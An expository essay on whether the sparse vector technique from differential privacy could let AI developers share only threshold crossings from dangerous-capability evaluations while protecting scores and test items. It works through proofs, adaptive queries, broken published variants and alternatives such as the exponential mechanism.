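# Sharing only alarm crossings from dangerous-capability tests: does the sparse vector technique protect AI developers who question each other adaptively?

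## The proposal, and the ideas needed to judge it

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing information computed from a sensitive dataset. An observer can learn very little about any single record from a release that meets the standard. Data holders usually meet it by adding random noise to each answer, and every further answer weakens the protection. The sparse vector technique, which Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors introduced in 2009, lets a data holder answer a long run of questions of the form "is this value above the threshold?" The protection then weakens mainly with the answers that come out "above". Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer (2020), in *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, count the technique among the most important tools in the field.

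AI developers test their models for the ability to help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They have reasons to warn each other when a model does alarmingly well, but also to keep nearly everything else about the model secret. The sparse vector technique seems well suited to this if most tests come out below the alarm level, because the privacy loss comes mainly from reporting results above it.

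Suppose five developers, A to E, have each run 25 tests of 200 items on their newest models, and have agreed on an alarm threshold of 120 items passed, or 60%. Developer A's model passes 118 items on a test of virology troubleshooting. When B asks about this test, A should answer "below", and B should not be able to work out whether the true figure was 118 or 30. B then answers "above" on a test of finding software flaws. C had planned to ask B about virology, but now asks about turning flaws into working attacks, and perhaps about a subset of the items or a higher threshold. Choosing the next question based on earlier answers is called adaptive querying, and a privacy guarantee that fails under it would be of little use to this group.

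No published scheme appears to apply the technique to a group of this kind. The case of the five developers is hypothetical, so any verdict on it must rely on theorems proved for other purposes and on the sharing arrangements that companies have documented.

### What each party wants to know, and to hide

Some safety commitments already depend on information about rivals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A second promise applies when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether either condition holds. Four reliable answers of "above" or "below" would supply some of that information,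 but not the part about rivals' safeguards.

Developers also have concrete reasons for secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a model's owner may want to keep from an outside evaluator, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the architecture, the training methods and the training datasets. There are several reasons to withhold the datasets. Data is expensive to collect, especially when people have to rate a model's outputs by hand. It may contain personal or otherwise harmful material, or content from users of the owner's other services, which data-protection law may forbid the owner to share. Some owners may also prefer not to disclose their data because secrecy helps them against copyright claims. In practice, developers disclose very little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System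 Card* (2026) describes the training data of the company's flagship model as "diverse datasets", filtered among other things to reduce personal information.

A developer in the group of five might therefore want to protect individual training records, the make-up of the whole corpus (how much virology it contains, say) and its exact test scores. The case for hiding scores is the weakest. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sorts information from biological safety tests by how widely it should circulate. It puts specifics of the training data in the most restricted tier, closed even to trusted networks, while a model's accuracy on benchmarks generally belongs in public reports. But it makes an exception close to the proposal. When results indicate that a model has crossed a capability threshold,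 researchers may choose to publish only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk. Developers also have a commercial reason to hide an unreleased model's score, because competitors could infer from it how far along the model is.

Evaluators have secrets too, chiefly the test items. Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons for hiding them. If items leak into training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, and in fields such as cybersecurity the items may themselves be dangerous to publish. Evaluators may also hide their scoring methods so that developers do not build models to fit them. Bucknall and colleagues speak of a mutual privacy problem when the evaluator and the owner each need something the other wants hidden. Each of the five developers plays both roles, because it holds scores on its own model and may have written tests that it would like the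 others to run.

A partner who receives only the one-bit result "above" cannot tell whether the model has a general skill or memorised the answer. Bucknall and colleagues recall the attention that GPT-4 drew for producing a picture of a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing language. The feat looks less impressive to anyone who knows that such drawings may have been in the training data.

### Capability evaluations and alarm thresholds

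A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm. It may use automatically graded questions, experts attempting a task with the model's help, or a controlled trial that compares people with and without access to the model. For the five developers, the score is the share of items passed, and a crossing is a score at or above the alarm threshold.

In practice, most companies that set capability thresholds describe them in words. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, nine of which had set capability thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for one class of biological and chemical weapons, for example, is a model's ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background. The company also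 says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. METR names xAI and Magic as the companies that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also encourages quantification, since its signatories undertake to define "measurable" tiers of risk.

The nearest thing to an alarm threshold is Google's "alert threshold". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds designed to warn that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, which may simply be a new alert threshold if the model is still far from that level.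 A bare "above" would be most useful to other developers at this stage, because crossing an alert threshold is a reason to investigate further and not yet a verdict. The fit is still imperfect, because Google's alert thresholds may draw on expert judgement and other information as well as test results, and sensitivity (defined below) is hard to determine for an expert's opinion.

Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold can take a lot of judgement, as a case from 2026 shows. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at a "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).) On 1 September, OpenAI's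 *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra had become the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that test material might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence together, not on any single score.

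The five developers could still agree on numerical thresholds for the automated part of such an assessment. They would be sharing an early warning based on test scores, which is less conclusive than a company's considered finding that its model is dangerous.

### What differential privacy promises

Let S be a dataset and let A be a procedure that takes a dataset, uses some randomness and produces an output. Kaplan and colleagues give the standard definition: A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set F of possible outputs,

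Pr[A(S) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ F] + δ.

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one protected unit, for example one person's record. The inequality must hold in both directions, since either dataset can be S. An observer would therefore have seen the same output with nearly the same probability if that one unit had been different. The number ε limits how much the probability can change. The factor is at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10, which guarantees almost nothing. The number δ is a small extra probability added to the bound. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy when δ is zero and approximate when δ is above zero.

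To keep the arithmetic simple, let developer A's dataset be the list of 200 passes and fails on the virology test, and let the protected unit be the result on one item. (A developer who worries about its training data would want a different unit, and the choice turns out to matter a great deal.)

Even a plain "above" or "below" needs noise to satisfy the definition. Suppose 119 items passed in one dataset and 120 in its neighbour, and the threshold falls between them. An exact answer is "above" with probability 0 for the first and probability 1 for the second, which violates the definition because no multiple of zero reaches one. An observer who already knew the other 199 results would learn the last one for certain.

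The amount of noise needed depends on the question's sensitivity, written Δ, which is the most that the true value can change between neighbouring datasets. The number of items passed has sensitivity 1, because changing one result moves the count by at most one. The share of items passed has sensitivity 1/200, and on a 20-item test like the one OpenAI built for Astra it would be 1/20, or five percentage points.

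The Laplace mechanism adds noise scaled to sensitivity. The data holder computes the true value f(S) and adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale b, whose density at x is (1/2b)·e^(−|x|/b). The distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides, and the noise is typically about b in size. Kaplan and colleagues state the basic theorem that the release satisfies pure differential privacy at level ε when b = Δ/ε. This holds because moving the true value by at most Δ changes the density at any given output by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε.

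If A releases its count of 118 at ε = 1, it adds Laplace noise of scale 1, and the published number will lie within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time. An observer can see that the model came close to the threshold, but cannot be confident about any single item. Someone who knows every other result and starts at even odds on whether the model passed item 57 can become at most 73% sure (own calculation).

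### Why many questions are expensive

Processing a private output further, without going back to the data, does not weaken its privacy guarantee. This property is called post-processing. B can compare A's noisy count with the threshold, forward it to C, or add up how many of the five have raised an alarm, and A's guarantee stays the same. The property holds because a computation that never uses the data cannot make two datasets easier to tell apart than they were from the output alone.

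Each new answer computed from the data adds to the privacy loss, and the rules for totalling these losses are called composition. Under the basic rule, the epsilons add, because the probability of a whole sequence of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. If each of k probabilities can change by a factor of at most e^ε between neighbouring datasets, their product can change by a factor of at most e^(kε). The total privacy loss that a data holder will accept is its privacy budget.

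Ten releases of a count at ε = 1 therefore add up to a privacy loss of ε = 10. The loss is real, because if A answers the same question ten times with fresh noise, B can average the replies, and the error of the average is typically below half an item. The cap on the observer's certainty about item 57 rises from 73% after one release to 99.995% after ten (own calculation).

A group of five would soon ask far more than ten questions. If four partners each put 25 questions to A about each of ten successive versions of its model, A must answer 1,000 questions. To keep the total at ε = 1 under basic composition, A can use only ε = 0.001 per answer, so each answer needs Laplace noise of scale 1,000, though the test has only 200 items. With that much noise, the answer would depend very little on the model's score. A model that failed every item would still draw the answer "above" 44% of the time,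 and a model that passed all 200 would draw it only 54% of the time (own calculation).

Better accounting reduces the noise, but not enough. Kaplan and colleagues note that composing k private procedures weakens the guarantee by a factor of roughly √k when the data holder accepts a small δ. With δ at one in a million, the standard form of that result reduces the noise scale for 1,000 answers from 1,000 to about 170 (own calculation), which is still most of the length of the test.

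A one-word comparison adds as much to A's total privacy loss as the noisy count behind it would. Each "below" adds its full share, even if 990 of the 1,000 answers are "below" and nobody acts on them. The sparse vector technique is designed to reduce this loss. In its basic form, AboveThreshold, the data holder adds noise to both the threshold and the values, and stops at the first "above". The total privacy loss does not grow with the number of "below" answers before it.

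Whether that rescues the proposal is disputed. One view is that the accounting holds even for adaptive questions, so the group need only apply a proved theorem. Another is that the theorem is sound, but most versions in use have departed from it and lost the protection, so a group of companies should expect to get it wrong too. A third is that noise is the wrong tool, and that contracts combined with enclaves (sealed hardware that runs a computation without exposing its inputs) would let developers share exact results more safely. Choosing between these views depends on four points: whether the guarantee holds when several developers ask at once and retrain their models on the answers; whether the protected unit is a test item, a training record or a whole training set; whether noisy alarms are accurate enough, and crossings rare enough, to produce the savings; and how much a patient questioner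 can reconstruct about scores and test items from a long run of threshold questions.

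## The view that the accounting holds: AboveThreshold and adaptive questions

On the first view, the five developers need no new mathematics. The theorem behind AboveThreshold already covers adaptive questions, whatever the questioner's motives or computing power.

The technique began as one step in a longer proof. In *On the Complexity of Differentially Private Data Release*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2009) wanted to publish an artificial dataset that would give nearly the right answers to a very large number of counting questions about a real one. The artificial dataset did well on most questions and badly on a few, and they needed to publish which were which. That took one bit per question, and the total privacy loss would have been far too large if every bit had counted separately. So they measured how far each artificial answer was from the true one, added noise to that distance, and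 published only whether the noisy distance exceeded a fixed limit. A distance well away from the limit almost certainly gives the same bit on any neighbouring dataset, so only the few distances near the limit could expose anything.

That version worked through a list of questions known in advance. Hardt and Rothblum (2010), in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, extended the idea to questions that arrive one at a time from an adaptive questioner. The data holder keeps a public estimate of the dataset and answers from it whenever it passes a noisy accuracy check. When the check fails, the holder publishes the true answer with noise added and corrects the estimate. In what Hardt and Rothblum called a "pay as you go" analysis, privacy loss comes only from borderline rounds, where the noisy difference between the estimated and true answers is near or beyond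 the limit. Each borderline round has at least a one-in-six chance of triggering a correction, so a scheme that stops after a set number of corrections is very unlikely to go through many times that number of borderline rounds.

In the lecture notes *The Sparse Vector Technique*, Roth (2011) separated the threshold test from this machinery and presented it as a standalone tool. Roth's version also published the noisy value behind each "above", which later turned out to break the guarantee. The version below does not publish that value.

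### AboveThreshold, line by line

Let developer A's dataset now be its results on all 25 tests, which makes 5,000 passes and fails, and let the protected unit still be the result on one item. A count of passed items still has sensitivity 1, whether it covers a whole test or a subset. For counts like these, Kaplan and colleagues state AboveThreshold in four steps:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold, once, and keep the result secret.
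2. For each new question, compute the true count and add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε.
3. If the noisy count is at least as large as the noisy threshold, answer "above" and stop.
4. Otherwise answer "below" and wait for the next question.

Suppose A runs this at ε = 1 with the threshold at 120, and the threshold noise happens to be +1.4. The noisy threshold is then 121.4 for the whole run. B asks about virology, where the true count is 118. The fresh noise is −2.3, so A compares 115.7 with 121.4 and answers "below". B asks about finding software flaws, where a count of 96 and noise of +6.0 give 102.0, and A again answers "below". B then asks about turning flaws into attacks. The count is 131, the noise is −3.2, and 127.8 clears the noisy threshold, so A answers "above" and the run ends. B has seen three words and none of the numbers. (A count as close to the threshold as 118 would draw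 a false "above" about a third of the time, by own calculation.)

### One charge for every "below"

Without noise on the threshold, the privacy loss would grow with the number of questions, even though each count carries noise of its own. Suppose A leaves the threshold at exactly 120 and B asks the same question 1,000 times. The true count is 110 on one dataset and 111 on its neighbour. A single "below" is about 1.2% more likely on the first dataset, but 1,000 in a row are about 200,000 times more likely (own calculation). Such a run is extremely improbable on either dataset, so a guarantee with a small δ could disregard it. Pure differential privacy allows no such exception, so without threshold noise no finite ε would cover every possible number of questions.

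A noisy threshold removes this growth, because an observer who sees a long run of "below" cannot tell a slightly lower score from a slightly higher threshold. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) gives the argument in a few lines.

Let S and S′ be neighbouring datasets. Write F_S(z) for the probability that k given questions all come out "below" on S when the noisy threshold equals z. Moving from S to S′ can raise any count by at most 1. If the noisy threshold also rises by 1, every comparison that came out "below" on S is at least as likely to come out "below" on S′. Therefore

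F_S(z) ≤ F_S′(z + 1).

One shift of the threshold handles all k comparisons together. The price of the shift depends only on the threshold noise. Let p(z) be the density of the noisy threshold. Because its noise has scale 2/ε, moving it by 1 changes the density by a factor of at most e^(ε/2):

p(z) ≤ e^(ε/2) · p(z + 1).

Multiplying the two inequalities and integrating over all values of z gives

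Pr[all k "below" on S] ≤ e^(ε/2) · Pr[all k "below" on S′].

The bound does not depend on k. At ε = 1 the factor is 1.65, so an observer who starts at even odds about item 57 and sees only "below" answers can become at most 62% sure, whether A gave ten such answers or ten million (own calculation).

The negative answers in a run together use a fixed part of the budget, ε/2 here, whether there is one "below" or a million, and even if no alarm ever sounds. People who work on the technique often describe negative answers as free, which would mislead a developer setting a budget if taken literally. Lyu and colleagues write in their introduction that each one "consumes none" of the budget, and Kaplan and colleagues write that ignoring such questions comes "(essentially) for free". If A starts a second run on the same results, with fresh threshold noise, it uses another ε/2 for the negative answers.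 A also can't reclaim the other half of ε if a run gives no positive answer, because the guarantee covers everything the mechanism might have output. Under the standard accounting, A should therefore count the whole ε against its budget when it opens the run.

### What the "above" costs

The other half of ε covers the answer that ends the run. Suppose the first k − 1 answers are "below" and answer k is "above". To handle the "below" answers, the proof has already raised the threshold by 1 on S′, which makes an "above" harder to reach. The count for question k may also be 1 lower on S′ than on S, so the noise on that count may have to be 2 higher to produce the same answer. With Laplace noise of scale 4/ε, a move of 2 changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The factors from the two halves multiply to at most e^ε, which is the promised guarantee.

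This also explains why the noise on each count has to be twice as large as the noise on the threshold. A run made up only of "above" answers would also use ε/2 of the privacy budget just once, by the same argument with the threshold shifted down. But this doesn't justify removing the noise on the counts, because a mixed run needs the threshold to go up for the "below" answers and down for the "above" answers, and Lyu and colleagues point out that the proof can shift it only one way.

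Their counterexample also applies to the developers. Suppose the model passes 119 items on a first test if it failed item 57, and 120 if it passed that item. On a second test it passes 120 either way. A adds noise to the threshold but not to the counts, and B asks about both tests. If the model failed item 57, B hears "below" and then "above" whenever the noisy threshold falls between 119 and 120, which at ε = 1 happens about 20% of the time (own calculation). If the model passed item 57, B can never hear those two answers, because both tests have the same count and so get the same answer. B would therefore know for certain, after hearing "below" and then "above", that the model failed the item.

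### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The proof so far has treated the k questions as given, while B makes them up along the way. The definition of privacy for this situation describes a game between a questioner and a mechanism, and Kaplan and colleagues set it out in the form now usual:

1. The mechanism receives the dataset S, which the questioner never sees.
2. In each round the questioner chooses a question from a permitted family, using everything that has happened so far.
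3. The mechanism returns an answer, and the questioner reads it.
4. When either side stops, the game outputs the full transcript of questions and answers.

The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible questioner, the transcript satisfies the usual inequality between S and S′. The transcript must include the questions, because a question B chose in response to an answer can reveal that answer.

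Adaptive questioning does no harm here, even though B can aim each question at whatever the last answer left uncertain, because B has only the answers to go on. Suppose first that B follows a fixed strategy with no randomness. B could then write the whole strategy down before the game as a tree, with a question at each node and a branch for each answer. The tree is the same whether A holds S or S′, so any given sequence of answers leads through the same questions in both cases. The argument for a fixed list of questions therefore applies to every sequence of answers. Switching between S and S′ changes only how likely A's answers are to send B down each path, and the theorem limits that change to a factor of e^ε.

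The tree barely branches for AboveThreshold because an "above" ends the run. B reaches the tenth question only after nine "below" answers, so a questioner with a fixed strategy could have submitted the whole list of questions at the start without losing anything.

B may also choose its questions at random or react to news from elsewhere. Hardt and Rothblum treat a randomised questioner as a collection of fixed strategies, one for each possible outcome of its coin flips. The bound holds for every strategy and therefore for the mixture. They require the questioner's coin flips to be independent of the mechanism's.

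This is part of a broader condition, that B's questions may depend on the protected data only through A's answers. In *A program logic for union bounds*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) make this condition explicit in the formal model they use to prove the technique's accuracy. The questioner in their model is a separate program with its own memory and no access to the mechanism's memory. In a group of companies, this separation would depend on how people and software behave, and it could fail in several ways.

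One case is an insider. An engineer at A who has seen the results might suggest that B ask about a particular subset of the virology items only because the model passed item 57. The question itself then reveals the result, and no amount of noise in the answer can hide it. The protection fails because the choice of question depends on the one result that is supposed to be secret. It would still hold if B knew the other 4,999 results and built its strategy around them, because the definition covers every questioner, including one with those results written into its tree.

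The noise can also leak. If A's software used a predictable random number generator, or took slightly longer to answer when the noisy count was close to the noisy threshold, B could learn about the threshold noise and use that to choose later questions. The total privacy loss from negative answers stays fixed only while the threshold noise remains unknown.

A also has to restrict which questions it answers. The proof requires every question to have sensitivity at most 1, and an adaptive questioner will try others. "Ten times the number of items passed" has sensitivity 10. A question whose value is 200 if the model passed item 57 and 0 otherwise has sensitivity 200, and the noise in AboveThreshold would barely hide the answer. A can reject both from their wording alone. It must decide without looking at its results, because a refusal that depended on them would be an extra answer that the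 privacy accounting does not include.

What other developers tell B is harmless to A, so long as their answers do not depend on A's protected data. (That becomes doubtful once developers train on what they learn from each other, and the theorem in this form covers one mechanism on one unchanging dataset.)

### More than one alarm

A mechanism that stops at its first "above" would be a poor warning system, so the group would want to set a cutoff c, the number of positive answers A can give before it must stop. The obvious method is to restart AboveThreshold after each alarm and add up the privacy losses by composition. For a total of ε = 1 and c = 3, each of the three runs gets ε = 1/3, so the threshold has noise of scale 6 and every count has noise of scale 12.

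Lyu and colleagues show that the restarts are unnecessary. Their version splits the budget into ε₁ for the threshold and ε₂ for the counts, and works as follows:

1. Draw threshold noise ρ from Lap(Δ/ε₁), once for the whole run.
2. For question i, with true value qᵢ and threshold Tᵢ, draw fresh noise νᵢ from Lap(2cΔ/ε₂).
3. Answer "above" if qᵢ + νᵢ ≥ Tᵢ + ρ, and "below" otherwise.
4. Stop after the c-th "above".

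Here Lap(b) means Laplace noise of scale b. The proof extends the earlier one to allow up to c positive answers. Raising the threshold by Δ covers every negative answer in the run, including those between alarms, and adds ε₁ to the privacy loss only once. Each positive answer then needs its own noise to make up a gap of at most 2Δ. With noise of scale 2cΔ/ε₂, each positive adds at most ε₂/c to the loss, so up to c of them add at most ε₂. The whole run therefore satisfies pure differential privacy at ε₁ + ε₂. B can now keep asking after an "above", so the strategy tree branches, but the argument about fixed paths still applies.

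The best evidence for the first view is that the sparse vector technique's noise does not grow with the number of questions. With ε = 1 split equally, Δ = 1 and c = 3, the threshold noise is Lap(2) and the noise on each count is Lap(12), whether there are 1,000 questions or a million, provided that no more than three come out "above". Answering 1,000 questions one by one within the same budget took noise of scale 1,000, or about 170 with a small δ. More questions give the noise more chances to cause a false answer, but they do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

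Each question can have its own threshold, as step 3 allows. Lyu and colleagues note that this changes little, because asking whether qᵢ exceeds Tᵢ is the same as asking whether qᵢ − Tᵢ exceeds zero. The group could therefore set a lower alarm threshold for virology than for cyberattack, and B could follow up an "above" by asking about a higher threshold on the same test. The group or the questioner must choose the thresholds, because if A picked them after looking at its scores, they would depend on the data in a way the proof does not cover.

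Lyu and colleagues also found two ways to reduce the noise. The first is to split the budget unevenly. The comparison in step 3 is most accurate when the ratio of ε₁ to ε₂ is 1 to (2c)^(2/3), which for c = 3 puts a little over three quarters of the budget on the counts. The second applies to what they call monotonic questions, whose values all move in the same direction (or stay the same) when one dataset replaces its neighbour. These questions need noise of scale only cΔ/ε₂, half the usual amount, and the best ratio becomes 1 to c^(2/3).

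The developers' questions are monotonic if they only count passed items. Changing item 57 from a fail to a pass can raise such a count or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Adding even one question about the number of failures, or about the gap between two tests, could make the set non-monotonic, so A would have to exclude such questions from the start. The halving also depends on the protected unit being an item result, because removing one training record might raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another.

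The table shows the effect for ε = 1, c = 3 and Δ = 1 (own calculations from these formulas). The last column gives the standard deviation of the combined noise in one comparison, measured in test items.

| Method | Threshold noise | Noise on each count | Combined noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AboveThreshold, restarted after each alarm | Lap(6) | Lap(12) | 19.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues, equal split | Lap(2) | Lap(12) | 17.2 |
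| Lyu and colleagues, best split | Lap(4.3) | Lap(7.8) | 12.6 |
| Pass counts only, equal split | Lap(2) | Lap(6) | 8.9 |
| Pass counts only, best split | Lap(3.1) | Lap(4.4) | 7.6 |

On a test of 200 items, A can therefore choose between noise of about 19 items and noise of about 8 with the same formal guarantee. The only drawback of the lower noise is a restriction on what B may ask.

A cutoff is awkward for a warning system because after the third "above", A must stop answering or use more of its budget, and the others most want to hear about a model that sets off three alarms. Kaplan and colleagues give an algorithm that does not stop after a fixed number of positive answers. Instead, it counts how often each record has contributed to a positive answer and deletes the record after k contributions. The noise then grows roughly with the square root of k, however many positives there are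 in total, provided a small δ is allowed. Alarms on different tests involve different items, so A could report an alarm on each of its 25 tests with k = 1.

However, the deletions would distort the answers to follow-up questions. With k = 1, an "above" on virology removes every virology item that the model passed. If B then asks about a higher threshold on the same test, no passed items remain to count, and A will almost certainly answer "below" even if the model passed all 200 items. The group would have to set k high enough to allow for the follow-up questions it expected, or treat any later "below" on that test as meaningless.

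### How thoroughly the proof has been checked

The theorem takes half a page, but proofs in this area have a record of errors, so it matters who has checked this one and how. Hsu's 2017 thesis, *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, calls the existing proofs "notoriously subtle" and gives the first formalised privacy proof for the technique. Each step follows an explicit rule of a logic designed for comparing two runs of a random program. Hsu wrote the proof on paper and did not check it by computer as part of the thesis.

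*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a project whose machine-checked results include pure differential privacy for a non-adaptive version of the technique, in which the questions form a fixed list. The paper describes the technique as working for adaptive questions too, but the machine-checked proof does not cover them. The missing step is the short argument about paths through a tree, which Hardt and Rothblum had already used in 2010. There is little reason to doubt that argument, but a group that wanted machine-checked assurance for adaptive questioning would need to add it to the proof and show that its own software matched the algorithm in the proof.

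## The view that the technique usually goes wrong in use

The second view is that the theorem is correct, but the developers probably wouldn't end up running the algorithm it describes. The best evidence for this view is a comparison by Lyu and colleagues of six versions of the sparse vector technique. Only two gave the privacy that their designers claimed. These were the new version that Lyu and colleagues proposed and the one in Dwork and Roth's 2014 textbook. The four faulty versions came from Roth's 2011 lecture notes and from papers by Lee and Clifton (2014), Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014), and Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015).

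The table applies all six versions to developer A's case, with a stated ε of 1, a cutoff of 3 and a sensitivity of 1 (own calculations from the published formulas). The last column gives the ε that each one actually guarantees.

| Version | Threshold noise | Noise on each count | Fault | Real ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Lap(2) | Lap(12) | None | 1 |
| Dwork and Roth (2014) | Lap(6), redrawn after each alarm | Lap(12) | None, but more noise than necessary | 1 |
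| Roth (2011) | Lap(2) | Lap(6) | Publishes the noisy count behind each alarm | No finite value |
| Lee and Clifton (2014) | Lap(4) | Lap(1.3) | Noise on counts ignores the cutoff | 4.75 |
| Stoddard and colleagues (2014) | Lap(2) | None | No noise on counts, no cutoff | No finite value |
| Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015) | Lap(2) | Lap(2) | No cutoff | No finite value |

Lyu and colleagues chose these six versions to explain how the errors arose, so four in six doesn't estimate how often the technique fails. But specialists wrote all four faulty versions and believed they had proved them private. The errors were also easy to miss because they mostly made the results more accurate. Lee and Clifton's version adds noise of scale 1.3 to each count, while a sound version adds noise of scale 12. Developers using it would see unusually reliable alarms and no sign that they had lost privacy.

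### How the errors arose, and how developers could repeat them

The error in Roth's notes is the one developers would most naturally repeat in a warning system. When A reports "above", its partners will want to know by how much, and A already has a noisy count. Publishing that count reveals that the noisy threshold lies at or below it, but the "below" answers add little privacy loss only while the threshold noise is secret.

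Suppose A runs Roth's version at ε = 1 with a cutoff of 1. B asks 25 times about a test on which the model passed either 120 or 121 items, depending on item 57, and hears "below" every time. A then raises an alarm on another test and publishes that test's noisy count, 120. B now knows that the noisy threshold was at most 120, which makes each earlier "below" 1.65 times more likely if the true count was 120 than if it was 121. Together the 25 answers favour 120 by a factor of about 270,000 (own calculation, adapted from a proof by Lyu and colleagues), where ε = 1 allows at most 2.72. Such a run is very unlikely, but pure differential privacy must hold for unlikely runs too. A can publish a number safely by drawing fresh noise for it and using a separate part of the privacy budget.

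Lee and Clifton were looking for sets of items that often occur together in a database. They put a quarter of the budget on the threshold and three quarters on the counts, but gave each count noise of scale Δ/(0.75ε) whatever the cutoff. In the proof, each positive answer has to make up a gap of 2Δ, and with this noise that adds 1.5ε to the loss. The threshold adds 0.25ε, so the total for c positive answers is

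0.25ε + 1.5cε = ((1 + 6c)/4) · ε.

With c = 50, a stated ε of 1 is really 75.25, so the most that an output's probability can change between neighbouring datasets rises from a factor of 2.72 to about 5 × 10³². Lyu and colleagues proved this upper limit. It can't be lowered in general, because some extremely unlikely outputs come arbitrarily close to it (own calculation). For questions that only count passed items, as Lee and Clifton's did in effect, the stated ε is multiplied by (1 + 3c)/4, which is 37.75 when c = 50.

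A could make this mistake by changing one number. AboveThreshold is designed to stop after one alarm, and at ε = 1 it adds noise of scale 4 to each count. If an engineer raised the cutoff from 1 alarm to 25 to keep the service from stopping, but didn't increase the noise, the real ε would be 13 (own calculation).

The two versions without a cutoff came from the same faulty reasoning. Chen, Xiao and colleagues removed the cutoff because Lee and Clifton's proof still seemed to work without it. Stoddard and colleagues also removed the noise on the counts, because the argument did not seem to need that either. The proof moved the threshold up for the "below" answers and down for the "above" answers. This treats each kind of answer as if it had its own threshold noise, but a single draw affects both. The earlier example of the two tests and item 57 shows how badly privacy can fail without noise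 on the counts.

Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) pointed out in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* that noise on the counts does not help much without a cutoff. B can ask the same question many times and take the majority answer, which removes the effect of the fresh noise. Their attack on real datasets recovered exact counts, especially small counts, with high accuracy. In A's case, B could raise the threshold one item at a time until the majority changed from "above" to "below". B could then do the same for a question whose true value is publicly known to be zero, such as the number of passes in an empty set of items. The distance between the two turning points would be A's exact score (own reasoning).

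A less obvious error affects questions about change. Suppose B asks whether A's score has moved by more than ten items, in either direction, since the last version. Hardt and Rothblum, among others, added noise to this kind of difference before taking its absolute value. The result could never be negative, so a single "below" showed that the noisy threshold was above zero. Lyu and colleagues explain that adding the noise after taking the absolute value fixes this.

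Chen and Machanavajjhala, who had co-written the Stoddard version, were the first to identify several of the faults, but one of their own proofs contained an error. They argued that no finite ε covers a version without a cutoff. They considered t questions answered "below" and t answered "above", and reasoned that the probabilities of those answers on two neighbouring datasets differ by a factor of at least κᵗ/2 for some κ greater than 1, which grows without limit as t increases. But κ depends on t and shrinks towards 1 as t increases, so the factor might not grow at all. Lyu and colleagues noticed the problem when the same reasoning appeared to prove that their own sound version was not private. The conclusion was still right, and Lyu and colleagues gave a different proof of it for the version by Chen, Xiao and colleagues.

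The two teams also described Lee and Clifton's algorithm differently. Chen and Machanavajjhala treated it as having no cutoff, while Lyu and colleagues included one and so could give it a finite privacy loss. A company that builds its software from a published description could face the same ambiguity.

### Whether a fixed set of tests needs the technique

Most of the recent uses that Lyu and colleagues reviewed did not need the technique, because the researchers knew all their questions in advance and wanted the few with the highest values. For that task, Lyu and colleagues recommend the exponential mechanism, which picks one option at random, with much higher probability for high scores. If test i has a count of qᵢ, the mechanism picks it with probability proportional to exp(εqᵢ/2Δ). At ε = 1 and Δ = 1, a test with ten more passes than another is about 150 times more likely to be picked.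 To find c tests, A runs the mechanism c times with a budget of ε/c each, removing the chosen test after every round.

Lyu and colleagues compared the sparse vector technique with the exponential mechanism on three real datasets and one artificial one, at ε = 0.1. One experiment tested how well each method picked the 150 most frequent items in web-search data. The average frequency of the exponential mechanism's choices was 15% below that of the true top 150. The shortfall was 59% for the best single-pass sparse vector version and 99% for the version with an equal budget split. Their formulas also favour the exponential mechanism for A's 25 tests. Suppose ε = 1, one test is above the threshold, the other 24 are below it, and A wants to identify the right one with 95% probability. The exponential mechanism requires every score to be about 6 items away from the threshold, while the standard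 guarantee for AboveThreshold requires about 55 (own calculation). That guarantee is cautious, so the real difference is smaller.

But the exponential mechanism ranks tests, so it would return three "top" tests even if the model had failed all 25. A could fix this by adding a dummy test with a constant score of 120 and stopping when the mechanism picks it.

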